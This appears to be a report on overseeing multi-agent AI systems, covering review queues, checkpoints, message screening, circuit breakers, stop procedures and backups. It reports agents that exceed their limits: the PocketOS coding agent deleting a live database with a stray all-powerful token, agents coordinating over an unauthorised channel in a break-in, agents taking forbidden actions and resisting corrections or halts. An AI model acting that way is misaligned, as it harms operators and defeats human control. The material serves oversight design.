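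Some of the teams interviewed for the study already had a language model score its confidence in each of the agent's responses. They sent the low-scoring responses to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Other teams reduced the need for approval by limiting what agents could do. One let its agents write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system.

### When the queue exceeds capacity

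Even well-chosen rules will sometimes escalate too much. Before a holiday, unusual orders might double the retailer's reviews from four an hour to eight. The queue would then grow by 2.4 actions an hour, and after four hours about ten would be waiting. The retailer has three reasonable responses:

- It can slow the agents. At half speed they would again produce four reviews an hour, and the reviewer would clear the backlog in about six hours.
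- It can pause low-priority work, such as restocking products that will last for weeks. If this removed half of the new reviews and half of the backlog, the queue would clear in about three hours without delaying urgent orders.
- It can add a second reviewer, who would also clear the backlog in about three hours. This person has to know the products, so the retailer needs to train them before the busy season.

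Pausing low-priority work is usually the best first step, because it takes effect immediately and has little downside. If the queue keeps growing, the retailer can slow the remaining agents until a second reviewer arrives.

Asking the reviewer to hurry is a bad solution. In interviews before their experiment, regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less carefully when short of time. Letting an action run automatically if nobody reviews it by a deadline is also risky, since the busiest hours would then have the least oversight. If a delay would leave shelves empty, the purchasing agent can order last year's quantity and hold only the amount above that for review.

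### The dispute over keeping a human in the loop

People disagree about whether human approval of agents' actions will remain viable. Mitchell and colleagues think it will, as long as developers design agents around the reviewer's needs. They argue that testing before deployment cannot replace a person's judgement, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list everything they might do.

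Even with a better interface, people could not review every action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved interface that cut the time people took to catch a wrong answer by about 15%. A similar saving would let the retailer's reviewer cover 2.3% of the actions instead of 2%. Rotating reviewers to keep them alert would require even more people. But if the retailer escalates only a few actions an hour, it can review each one under the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

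Designers can also make each review more useful by letting the reviewer change an action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major agent platforms are moving toward this. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds information before it runs. A buyer could then correct the order to 10,500 units instead of refusing it.

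Many security specialists would rather use automatic limits and leave only the exceptions to people. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, warning that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by agents. A breach can take as little as 30 seconds, and a 10.8-minute review takes more than 20 times as long. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

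Speed is a weaker argument against human review in purchasing, where most orders can wait an hour. Cost is a stronger one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main benefit of agents, their autonomy. A retailer that needed 51 reviewers for seven agents would probably be better off without the agents.

Automatic limits can keep the workload manageable for one reviewer, as long as they stop few actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and the limits stop 80% of the bad actions and 1% of the good ones. Out of 280 actions an hour, the reviewer would receive about three, and roughly one in 13 of those would be bad. If the limits stopped 5% of the good actions instead, the retailer would need three reviewers, and only about one in 63 escalated actions would be bad. With so many false alarms, the reviewers would find it harder to stay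 attentive. Limits set in advance can also miss errors that look ordinary, such as the forecast of 12,500 units.

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, among other examples. He says OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately, although early reports described a single agent. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then took part in the break-in.

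The number of agents is a poor measure of the reviewer's workload. The retailer's system would satisfy Davenport's limit, yet its seven agents produce 50 times as many actions as one person can review. One person could review them all only if each agent took less than one consequential action an hour. Forty agents that each took one such action in an eight-hour day would produce only five an hour.

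The number of agents matters more for unexpected interactions. Seven agents have 42 possible one-way links between them, while 1,200 have more than 1.4 million, so no person could watch for every unauthorised channel. Davenport is right that large groups are harder to monitor, but offers no evidence for a limit of ten agents. A ban on larger groups would also prevent some useful work. Davenport acknowledges that a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, where people can check the finished proof without approving each step.

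A limit on consequential actions per hour would be more useful to the retailer than a limit on the number of agents. If its rules escalate three of every 200 actions, going from 200 to 400 actions an hour would produce six escalations an hour, which is more than one reviewer can handle. The reviewer's workload would increase by the same amount whether the retailer had bought more agents or made the existing ones faster.

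## Choosing where to place checkpoints

A checkpoint is where work waits until a person or an automatic check approves it. Its place in the workflow largely determines how much damage it can prevent. If a reviewer corrects the forecast of 105,000 units before any other agent reads it, only one number has to change. By the time the payments agent receives the invoice, at least seven of the ten or so actions in the cascade have happened, some of them taken by the supplier.

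### Four kinds of checkpoint

Approval before an action lets a person accept or refuse a single step, such as sending an order. A check at a handoff examines what one agent passes to the next, and software can often do this alone. Staged release lets part of an action go ahead and holds the rest until there is evidence that the first part was right. A final check compares the result with the original request. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report recommends this check because each agent can do its part correctly and the combined result can still differ from what the user wanted.

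| Checkpoint | What waits | Typical delay at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action | About 39 minutes (28 in the queue and 10.8 for the review) |
| Check at a handoff | The message | Under a second for a fixed rule, longer if a language model does the checking |
| Release in stages | Part of the action | Days or weeks, until the first results arrive |
| Check of the final result | The finished work | One review, plus all the rework if the result is wrong |

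Release in stages has the longest delay, but it can limit the damage from errors that nobody notices. Suppose the forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 12,500, an error too small to look odd. If the retailer orders half, or 6,250 units, and waits for two weeks of sales before ordering more, the sales will point to a total of about 10,500, and the second order can be 4,250. The drawbacks are a second delivery, perhaps a lost bulk discount, and some risk of running out. Staging helps much less with the tenfold error, because half of 105,000 is already five times what the retailer needs.

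### Structured handoffs

In a structured handoff, agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. Software checks each field and stops the work if a value is missing or out of range. In the flight-booking example from Reid and colleagues, an empty departure airport field would have made the booking agent ask for the airport instead of assuming one.

The retailer's purchase order could have these fields:

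| Field | Format rule | Value in the wrong order | Format check | Comparison with past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Code in the catalogue | A valid code | Pass | Pass |
| Quantity | Whole number from 1 to 200,000 | 105,000 | Pass | **Fail:** ten times last year's sales |
| Delivery date | Date in the future | In ten days | Pass | Pass |
| Source of the quantity | Number of a stored forecast | A valid number | Pass | Pass |
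| Approval | "Not needed", "waiting" or "given" | Not needed | Pass | **Fail:** this quantity needs approval |

The quantity passes the format check because the retailer sells some products by the hundred thousand, so the general limit has to be high. It fails the comparison because the retailer's limit for this product is three times last year's sales, or about 31,500 units.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) demonstrates the same difference with a pricing agent that applies a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. The arithmetic and format are correct, so only a check against the contract stops the invoice. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), a small pilot, also suggests that formats have a limited effect, because formal descriptions of an agent's tools reduced badly formed requests but not badly chosen ones. The agent completed none of its tasks under any condition,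 so the pilot cannot show whether better formats lead to better results.

Free text can also weaken an instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines handoffs in which one agent had correctly found a reason not to proceed, such as a missing security approval. Summaries and plans often reduced this to a mild caveat. In one set of 128 runs with such weakened handoffs, the next agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Forbidden actions fell to zero when the researchers added four fields: whether the work must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime.

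The stop field mattered most. Without it, the agent still chose the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs, while removing any one of the other three fields led to none. The agent was told not to let caveats stop it, so a more cautious agent would probably have done better than 85.2% without the fields. For the retailer, an order with "waiting" in the approval field should also name the buyer who can approve it and the quantity to order in the meantime.

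### Whether checks at handoffs improve decisions

Structured fields alone may help very little. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one agent read a request and pass its requirements to two workers and a final decision-maker. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs when the agents used free text and in 56.2% when they used structured fields.

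In a third version, the first agent turned each requirement into a rule that software could test, and the software refused any decision that still broke a rule after one attempt to repair it. Violations fell to 14.6%, but correct decisions still made up 43.8% of runs, the same as with structured fields. In another 39.6% of runs, the system refused to decide. At the retailer, a person would have to deal with each of those refusals.

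Results with two other models were less favourable. With structured fields alone, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With the testable rules added, these figures rose to 11.1% and 16.7%, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the increases could be due to chance. The likely weak point is the agent that writes the rules, because software cannot enforce a requirement that this agent has left out or misstated. When the researchers gave Qwen's system a correct set of rules, none of its final decisions broke a requirement.

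Software seems to be a better checker than a language model when the requirement can be written as a rule. In further runs with Qwen, where an attacker tried to mislead the agents, software flagged 78.7% of 61 wrong decisions and a language model flagged 59.0%. The software also raised far fewer false alarms.

A badly configured check can be worse than none. Elina, whose company developed the checking software, tested it in six simulated workflows and reviewed all 94 times it halted work. Thirty-five were false alarms caused by faults in the checks. If those false alarms are counted as failed work, the checked version did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows. The first version of the paper missed this because it scored many false alarms as prevented errors. The retailer should therefore use past records to see what its rules would have stopped, as well as how often.

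### Screening messages claim by claim

A fixed rule works for a quantity, but agents also exchange reports and explanations. Xie and colleagues developed a screening layer for such messages, which works as follows:

1. Software intercepts each message before the recipient can read it and splits it into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed, and labels it confirmed, contradicted or uncertain.
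3. It handles uncertain claims according to one of three policies. The lightest forwards them with a warning. The middle policy verifies those from influential agents, such as ones that summarise or decide, and forwards the rest with a warning. The strictest verifies them all, using outside evidence and a language model.
4. If a claim is contradicted or turns out to be false, the sender gets the message back with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the software removes claims that are still contradicted and forwards those that are still uncertain with a stronger warning.

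Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into three frameworks and compared the screening layer with three other methods. In the first method, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. In the second, a guard checked whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. The third checked only whether work moved between agents along permitted routes. Costs are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language model providers usually charge by.

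| Method | Final product free of the false claim | Usable product free of the claim | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, lightest policy | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, middle policy | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, strictest policy | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
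| Check of routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The second column of results matters more to a company. The guard on whole messages kept the false claim out of most final products, but usually by leaving no usable product. Removing a single claim damages the rest of the work much less than blocking a whole message. The strictest screening policy used 2.7 times as many tokens as the lightest but raised the share of usable products by only five percentage points.

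The paper reports preventing final adoption in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is an average for the lightest policy. In LangGraph, the same setting succeeded in only 58% of runs when the false claim was presented as company policy. The averages also include plain messages, which seldom do harm even without screening. Without them, the averages for the three policies are 86%, 90% and 93%.

The software had to block messages to be effective. When it could detect a false claim but not hold back messages, only 3.1% of final products were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. A dashboard warning that lets work continue might be equally ineffective.

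The first comparison in the screening layer uses a small language model because the researchers had limited computing power. It wrongly confirmed 2.3% of unsupported claims, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly confirmed 20.5% and a larger version of the same model confirmed none. These percentages are uncertain because they come from a test set of only 52 claims. The later verification relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, and a company would have to supply its own.

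At the retailer, the forecast of 105,000 units would count as uncertain unless the confirmed record included past sales. The lightest policy would forward it with a warning, which the planning agent might ignore. The middle policy could too, because the forecasting agent sends its work to only two others and so may not look influential. The retailer should instead verify the claims with the greatest reach.

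### The advantage of correcting errors early

Xie and colleagues also measured how much contaminated work had accumulated when a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 rounds for a correction at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. By then, later agents had built on the false claim, so their work needed correcting too. This measure does not show that late corrections fail more often, though agents in the AI Village did resist one during their search for an invented contact list.

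*The Hallucination Snowball* compared checks at different points in a chain of four agents. The researchers inserted wrong numbers after the first agent and checked for them with software that had the correct ones. When the software checked every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report. When it checked only at the end, 58.4% remained, only slightly fewer than the 60.7% without any check.

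The comparison somewhat understates the value of a final check, because the one tested could flag an error but not get it corrected. A final check that could hold back the report would be more useful. Late checking is less effective than early checking, but it still helps. In a separate test, software that had the correct numbers detected 92% of the errors straight after the first agent and 67% in the finished text.

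The first check provided most of the benefit, catching 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three together. The third caught only 10.7%, partly because about three-quarters of the errors were no longer in the text by then. The three checks added about 0.9 seconds and lowered the reports' score for internal consistency to 3.93 out of 5, from 4.44 with a check only at the end. In about a third of the cases caught, the next agent left out the wrong number without adding the right one, so a check should supply the correct value along with the objection.

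The paper recommends checking just before a step that makes a fact harder to verify, such as combining several agents' work or saving a claim to shared memory. Its results may not apply to small errors, because the planted dollar amounts were wrong by 15% to 40%. The retailer also has no correct answers for future demand, but it can check the past sales on which a forecast relies.

### The catch rate a checkpoint needs

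The growth condition for a group of agents with loops gives a rough idea of how good screening has to be. A false claim multiplies if β × ρ (transmission times the density of links) is greater than δ (correction). If screening stops a share *c* of false claims in every message, β falls to (1 − *c*) × β. To prevent growth, *c* therefore has to satisfy

*c* > 1 − δ ÷ (β × ρ)

For the mesh of five agents that Xie and colleagues tested, β is 0.37, ρ is 4 and δ is 0.025. The product β × ρ is 1.48, so screening must stop 1 − 0.025 ÷ 1.48, or about 98%, of false claims. If the agents had other ways to correct themselves, such as access to the original data, δ would be higher and the screening could be less strict:

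| Correction rate δ | Share that screening must stop | Reviewers needed per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (measured) | 98% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 3 |

The last column assumes that each reviewer catches 39% of errors, as in the coding study, and, generously, that their mistakes are independent. Even at a δ of 0.3, four 10.8-minute reviews would take 43 minutes of people's time per message. Giving agents access to the original data is likely to be much cheaper than adding reviewers.

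The calculation treats each message as a new chance to catch the claim, but a checker that misses a claim once will probably miss it again. Screening that stops 98% of claims on average could still let one particular claim through every time. The values of β and δ come from the codeword experiment, so they are only a rough guide.

For short jobs, the threshold can be stricter than necessary. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to a mesh of four agents before and after adding the screening layer. With the lightest policy, β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, which was still above the threshold because the fitted δ was zero. Even so, only 17% of the agents had adopted the false claim at the end, compared with 76% without screening. If adoption grows by 15% a round, it takes about five rounds to double, and the job may be finished by then.

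The threshold can also be far too lenient. It requires no screening for the retailer's agents because they have no loop, so the retailer should instead follow an error along its path. If a checkpoint stops 80% of wrong forecasts, the other 20% continue. A second checkpoint could stop half of those, leaving 10% of the original errors, provided it uses different evidence from the first.

### Removing links instead of adding reviewers

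If a check catches a smaller share of errors in tests than required, a company should remove links before it adds reviewers. The best links to remove are those that close a loop, because the remaining checks then only have to catch errors passing along a path. At the retailer, keeping the managers' summaries out of the folder of sales reports costs nothing and prevents the only likely loop.

Reducing the number of links may barely lower the required catch rate. Changing the five-agent mesh to a two-way star lowers ρ from 4 to 2. Assuming δ is 0.3, the required catch rate would fall from 80% to 59% if β stayed at 0.37. But Xie and colleagues measured a β of 0.67 in the star, which puts the required rate at 78%. A company that rearranges its agents therefore has to measure transmission again.

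Some links are worth keeping because they bring in independent evidence, so the better candidates for removal are links that only repeat another agent's conclusion.

A company with a limited budget can add checks one at a time, placing each where it removes the most error per dollar. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) analyses this method for systems in which a few strong, expensive models correct many cheap ones. In its mathematical model, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction in error for the same budget. A companion paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), warns that late corrections, if too strong, can destabilise the modelled group of agents. The paper's experiment with language models did not establish that this happens when agents check facts in ordinary work.

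### Three checkpoints for the retailer

The retailer's first checkpoint should be at the forecast, before either the planning agent or the reporting agent reads it. All six other agents eventually rely on this number, and the sales report behind it is still easy to consult at this point. Software can compare every sales figure the forecasting agent read from a chart with the retailer's sales database. This takes less than a second and would catch both 105,000 and 12,500. A forecast of more than three times last year's sales also goes to a buyer, who should see the original chart next to the number.

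The second checkpoint belongs between the purchasing agent and the supplier, because this is the last point at which the retailer can stop an order on its own authority. It is needed even if the forecasts are right, since the planning or purchasing agent could choose the wrong product or order the same goods twice. Software checks the order's fields and compares the quantity with past orders, and a buyer approves orders that are unusually large or cost more than $50,000. The buyer can also release a large order in stages. At about one review an hour, most orders would go through without needing the buyer's approval.

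The third checkpoint should come before payment, which the retailer can rarely reverse. The original request here is to have enough goods to sell, so checking the invoice against the order is not enough. Software should also compare the invoice with the goods received and actual sales, and send any mismatch to a person. If the supplier requires payment before delivery, that comparison has to rely on sales alone. This checkpoint would come too late to prevent the rush order or the truck booking, but it could catch supplier errors, such as a wrong price or an invoice sent twice.

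Putting the third checkpoint at the managers' summary instead would be less useful, because no agent acts on the summary and its records would all agree. The truck booking would be a better place to stop wasted transport, but the retailer has no authority over the supplier's and carrier's agents.

### Signs of a badly placed checkpoint

A long queue can mean that the checkpoint comes after one decision has turned into many. If a single wrong stock target produces 30 orders, the buyer has to review all 30, when reviewing the target would have been enough. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long items have been in the queue, how many approvals each reviewer makes per hour, how long each review takes, and how often reviewers overrule the agents.

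Near-total approval is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the agents are doing well. The retailer can compare the reviewer's refusal rate with the rate it would expect. If one in 13 escalated actions is bad and the reviewer catches 39% of those, the reviewer should refuse about 3%. A run of 100 approvals would then happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Such a run may mean that the reviewer has stopped reading, or sees only records that agree with one another. In the second case, moving the checkpoint closer to the original source would help more than asking the reviewer to take greater care.

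The clearest sign of a misplaced checkpoint is that people keep finding errors downstream that it should have caught. For each error, the retailer should record where it began, which checkpoints it passed and what evidence exposed it. If the warehouse repeatedly discovers oversized orders when the trucks arrive, and comparing them with last year's sales would have exposed them, the retailer should make that comparison at the forecast stage.

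## Stopping a spreading failure and undoing its effects

If an error gets past every checkpoint, someone has to stop the agents and repair what they have done. There are few detailed accounts of companies doing this with AI agents, but trading firms have long used programs that act faster than people can follow. In one instructive failure, an automatic pause came just before the recovery, and in another, people watched unwanted trades pile up for 45 minutes.

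### The five-second pause of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the timeline from the market regulators' staff report. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders' programs bought and resold contracts, which raised trading volume and let the program sell faster. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

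At that moment, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. More than half of that rise came in the first three minutes, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate.

The pause did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

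### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 it made 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US market regulator, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading and turned 212 orders into the 4 million trades.

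From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on this warning because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

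The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If it had grown evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

### What the two cases mean for agents

Both cases support stopping a system automatically when it exceeds a limit, since people may take too long to understand what is happening. Knight's attempted repair also shows that an earlier version may not be safe. A company that undoes a recent change to its agents could bring back an older fault.

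A five-second pause would do little for the retailer, because its agents would resume with the forecast of 105,000 units still in their files. Traders could use the time to reconsider what the contracts were worth, but the retailer's agents have to stay paused until somebody corrects the number. They are also harder to stop, because they act through several systems, while the exchange could stop all trading in the contract at a single point. The retailer can only ask the supplier and carrier to stop their own agents.

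### The order of a stop

The retailer could stop its agents in five steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** Software between the agents and their tools refuses anything that would change a record or reach an outsider, including actions already in a queue.
2. **Pass the halt to every sub-agent.** A sub-agent is an agent that another agent has started. It may keep working after its parent stops, so the software needs a current list of all running agents and has to confirm that each has halted.
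3. **Revoke credentials.** These are the passwords and access tokens that let agents use other systems. Revoking them blocks any agent that the halt missed. The retailer should include every credential the agents could read, even those they were not supposed to use.
4. **Freeze shared files.** Nobody can edit them, and agents cannot read the suspect ones, so the wrong forecast can't spread further.
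5. **Preserve the record.** Staff copy the logs, messages and agents' memories before restarting or restoring anything, because either step could overwrite the evidence.

The halt should pause agents rather than shut them down, since a shutdown could erase their working memory. One command should run all five steps. The retailer's own agents take an action every 18 seconds, so a manual stop that took ten minutes would allow about 33 more actions. The person on duty also needs written authority to give the command without first finding a manager.

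### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. It can stop all ordering, while a checkpoint holds only one order. This is useful when each action looks normal but the total does not, as with Knight's trades. If the purchasing agent split its order for 105,000 units into 30 orders of 3,500, each could pass the checkpoint. A circuit breaker should therefore add up the units ordered for a product over, say, 30 days.

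The limit has to allow for seasonal peaks. Suppose the product sells 10,500 units in June and sold 40,000 last December, its busiest month on record. This December the retailer needs 42,000.

| Limit on units ordered in 30 days | 105,000 in June (error) | 42,000 in June (error) | 105,000 in December (error) | 42,000 in December (genuine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 31,500 | Stops | Stops | Stops | **Stops wrongly** |
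| Fixed at 60,000 (1.5 times the busiest month) | Stops | **Misses** | Stops | Allows |
| Three times the same period last year | Stops | Stops | **Misses** | Allows |
| Whichever of the last two limits is lower | Stops | Stops | Stops | Allows |

The combined limit, 31,500 in June and 60,000 in December, handles all four cases correctly. If the agent splits the June order, the breaker blocks the tenth small order, but nine have already gone out, so the retailer still has three times what it needs. For holidays whose dates change each year, such as Easter, the comparison should use the matching weeks.

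Exchanges also set limits relative to recent values. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, trading late in the day pauses for two minutes if a price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. Other limits apply to daily falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The retailer could similarly respond in stages, alerting a buyer at twice last year's quantity and halting orders for that product at the combined limit. It could halt all purchasing only if total spending reached a set limit.

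### Time limits and caps on the number of agents

A time limit stops an agent when its permission isn't renewed, even if a halt command fails to reach it. If permission lasts 15 minutes, a sub-agent that takes 40 actions an hour can take at most ten more after renewals end. The software that controls the agent's tools has to enforce the limit, since the agent might ignore its own deadline.

A cap on how many agents can run at once should cover the whole system, because limiting how many sub-agents each agent can start does not prevent rapid growth. If one agent starts three others and each new agent does the same, there are 364 agents after five rounds. At 40 actions an hour each, they would take 14,560 actions an hour. A system-wide cap of 20 agents would limit the total to 800.

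Time limits can interrupt an agent halfway through its work. If the payments agent pays an invoice but stops before recording the payment, another agent might pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the software should give each payment a unique number and store it before sending the money. An agent that finds a payment not marked as complete can then use the number to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

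### How a stop can spread

A stop can also cause a cascade. During the flash crash, many small investors had stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. These orders were meant to limit losses, but they triggered sales when there were few buyers, which pushed some prices down further.

At the retailer, stopping only the forecasting agent could leave the planning agent without a forecast. If the planning agent treats the missing forecast as zero, it will cut the stock target, and the purchasing agent will stop ordering goods that customers want. Each agent therefore needs a safe response to missing input. For instance, the planning agent could use last year's sales and label the figure as a substitute.

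Restarting is risky too. After a three-hour halt, about 600 actions would be waiting. If three in every 200 need review, releasing them together would give the reviewer nine cases at once, or more than an hour and a half of work. The retailer should instead restart the agents in the order that work passes between them, starting with the forecasting agent, and check the first results from each before starting the next. It should also discard waiting actions that rely on the wrong forecast.

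Agents that repair software could make a halt harder to maintain. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts a failure in which such agents make the problem worse and people have to fight them for control. A repair agent could easily mistake a deliberate halt for an outage and restart everything, so the halt should cover repair agents too.

### How often to create save points

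Once the agents have stopped, the company may be able to return the system to a save point, which is a stored copy of its earlier state. Frequent save points take up time, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. A formula published by the computer scientist John Young in 1974 balances the two:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 2 minutes and failures are 400 minutes apart on average, the interval is √(2 × 2 × 400) = √1,600, or 40 minutes.

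To see why, let *T* be the interval, *C* the time to save and *M* the average time between failures. Saving takes up *C* ÷ *T* of the time. A failure happens halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys *T* ÷ 2 minutes of work, which is *T* ÷ 2*M* of the time overall. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

| Interval | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
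| 10 minutes | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 40 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 80 minutes | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 160 minutes | 1.25% | 20% | 21.25% |

The interval does not have to be exact. One half as long or twice as long as the best adds only 2.5 percentage points.

### Silent defects and older copies

The formula assumes that people notice a failure at once and that the latest save point is therefore good. But a silent defect goes unnoticed while the system keeps saving the error. Wang and colleagues measured a median delay between error and symptom of 67% of a run, which would be 6.7 hours in a ten-hour run. With a save point every 40 minutes, the latest ten would all contain the error.

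If a defect goes unnoticed for an average of 200 minutes, each failure undoes about 220 minutes of work instead of 20. The total overhead in the example rises from 10% to 60%, and saving more often would not help because the 50-point increase depends only on how long detection takes. The retailer needs to find errors sooner and keep some saved copies for longer.

Cloud providers already offer backups made at staggered intervals. *Backups*, a guide from the software and database host Railway, describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If the retailer discovered a wrong forecast after ten days, every daily copy would contain it. The newest clean weekly copy would be between 10 and 17 days old.

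Even an old copy may contain errors. Before relying on a save point, the retailer should compare the saved sales figures with an independent source, such as till records, and test whether the copy can be restored. It should label copies that pass and keep at least one from before the last important change to the agents.

Save points for linked agents also have to match. If the retailer restored only the forecasting agent, the planning agent would still have the wrong stock target. If it restored the purchasing agent to a time before the order, that agent might order again. The retailer has to save its agents and shared files together, and keep a separate list of orders and payments so that a restore cannot erase it.

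### PocketOS and the deleted backup

Save points can't be relied on if an agent can delete them. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes how an agent did this on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

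The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation, including deletion, and the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backup stored with it. The founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent explicit safety rules. He was at his computer during the deletion but had no time to intervene.

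At first, Railway indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But Railway kept separate disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive said staff restored the data within 30 minutes of his contact with Crane. Railway then made wider use of its 48-hour delay on deletions, which gives customers time to cancel a mistaken deletion.

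PocketOS recovered because the agent could not access one set of copies. The retailer should keep its save points in an account that none of its agents' credentials can open. Agents may ask for a new save point, but deleting one should require a person and a waiting period. The retailer should also search the agents' files for forgotten tokens, since telling agents not to use them is weak protection.

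The incident also shows why operators should halt an agent before revoking its credentials. An agent that is still running when it loses access may treat the loss as a problem to solve and look for another way in.

### What a company can restore and what it has to offset

A company can restore its own files from a save point, but doing so won't bring back money it has paid or cancel an order a supplier has already received. The company has to offset those effects with a new action, called a compensating action, such as a refund.

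Suppose the product costs $2 a unit and the retailer has already paid $210,000 for 105,000 units:

| Effect of the wrong forecast | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and stock target | Restore or correct the numbers | Nothing, once every copy is right |
| Managers' summary | Send a correction | Decisions based on the first version |
| Reserved warehouse space | Cancel the reservation | A fee |
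| Order | Ask the supplier to take back 94,500 units | A fee of $18,900, if the supplier charges 10% |
| Payment | Ask for a refund of $189,000 | Weeks without the money |
| Truck booking | Ask the supplier to cancel the extra trucks | A fee, or trucks that arrive anyway |

The retailer has to correct the forecast and stock target first. If it cancels the order while the target is still 105,000, the purchasing agent may detect a shortage and order the goods again. After that, the most urgent repairs are those with a deadline, such as cancelling the order before the supplier ships it.

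A compensating action can also go wrong, so a person should approve the large ones. The earlier the retailer finds the error, the fewer of these actions it will need.

### How well agents repair their own errors

Having agents make these repairs themselves would save time, but most do it poorly. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as customer service for a phone company. In one case, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong line and received a success message. The researchers recreated the state just after each error and had 12 models continue with different amounts of help.

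A complete recovery meant correcting the error, leaving other protected data intact and finishing the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error.

| Help given to the agent | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 15% |
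| Told which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

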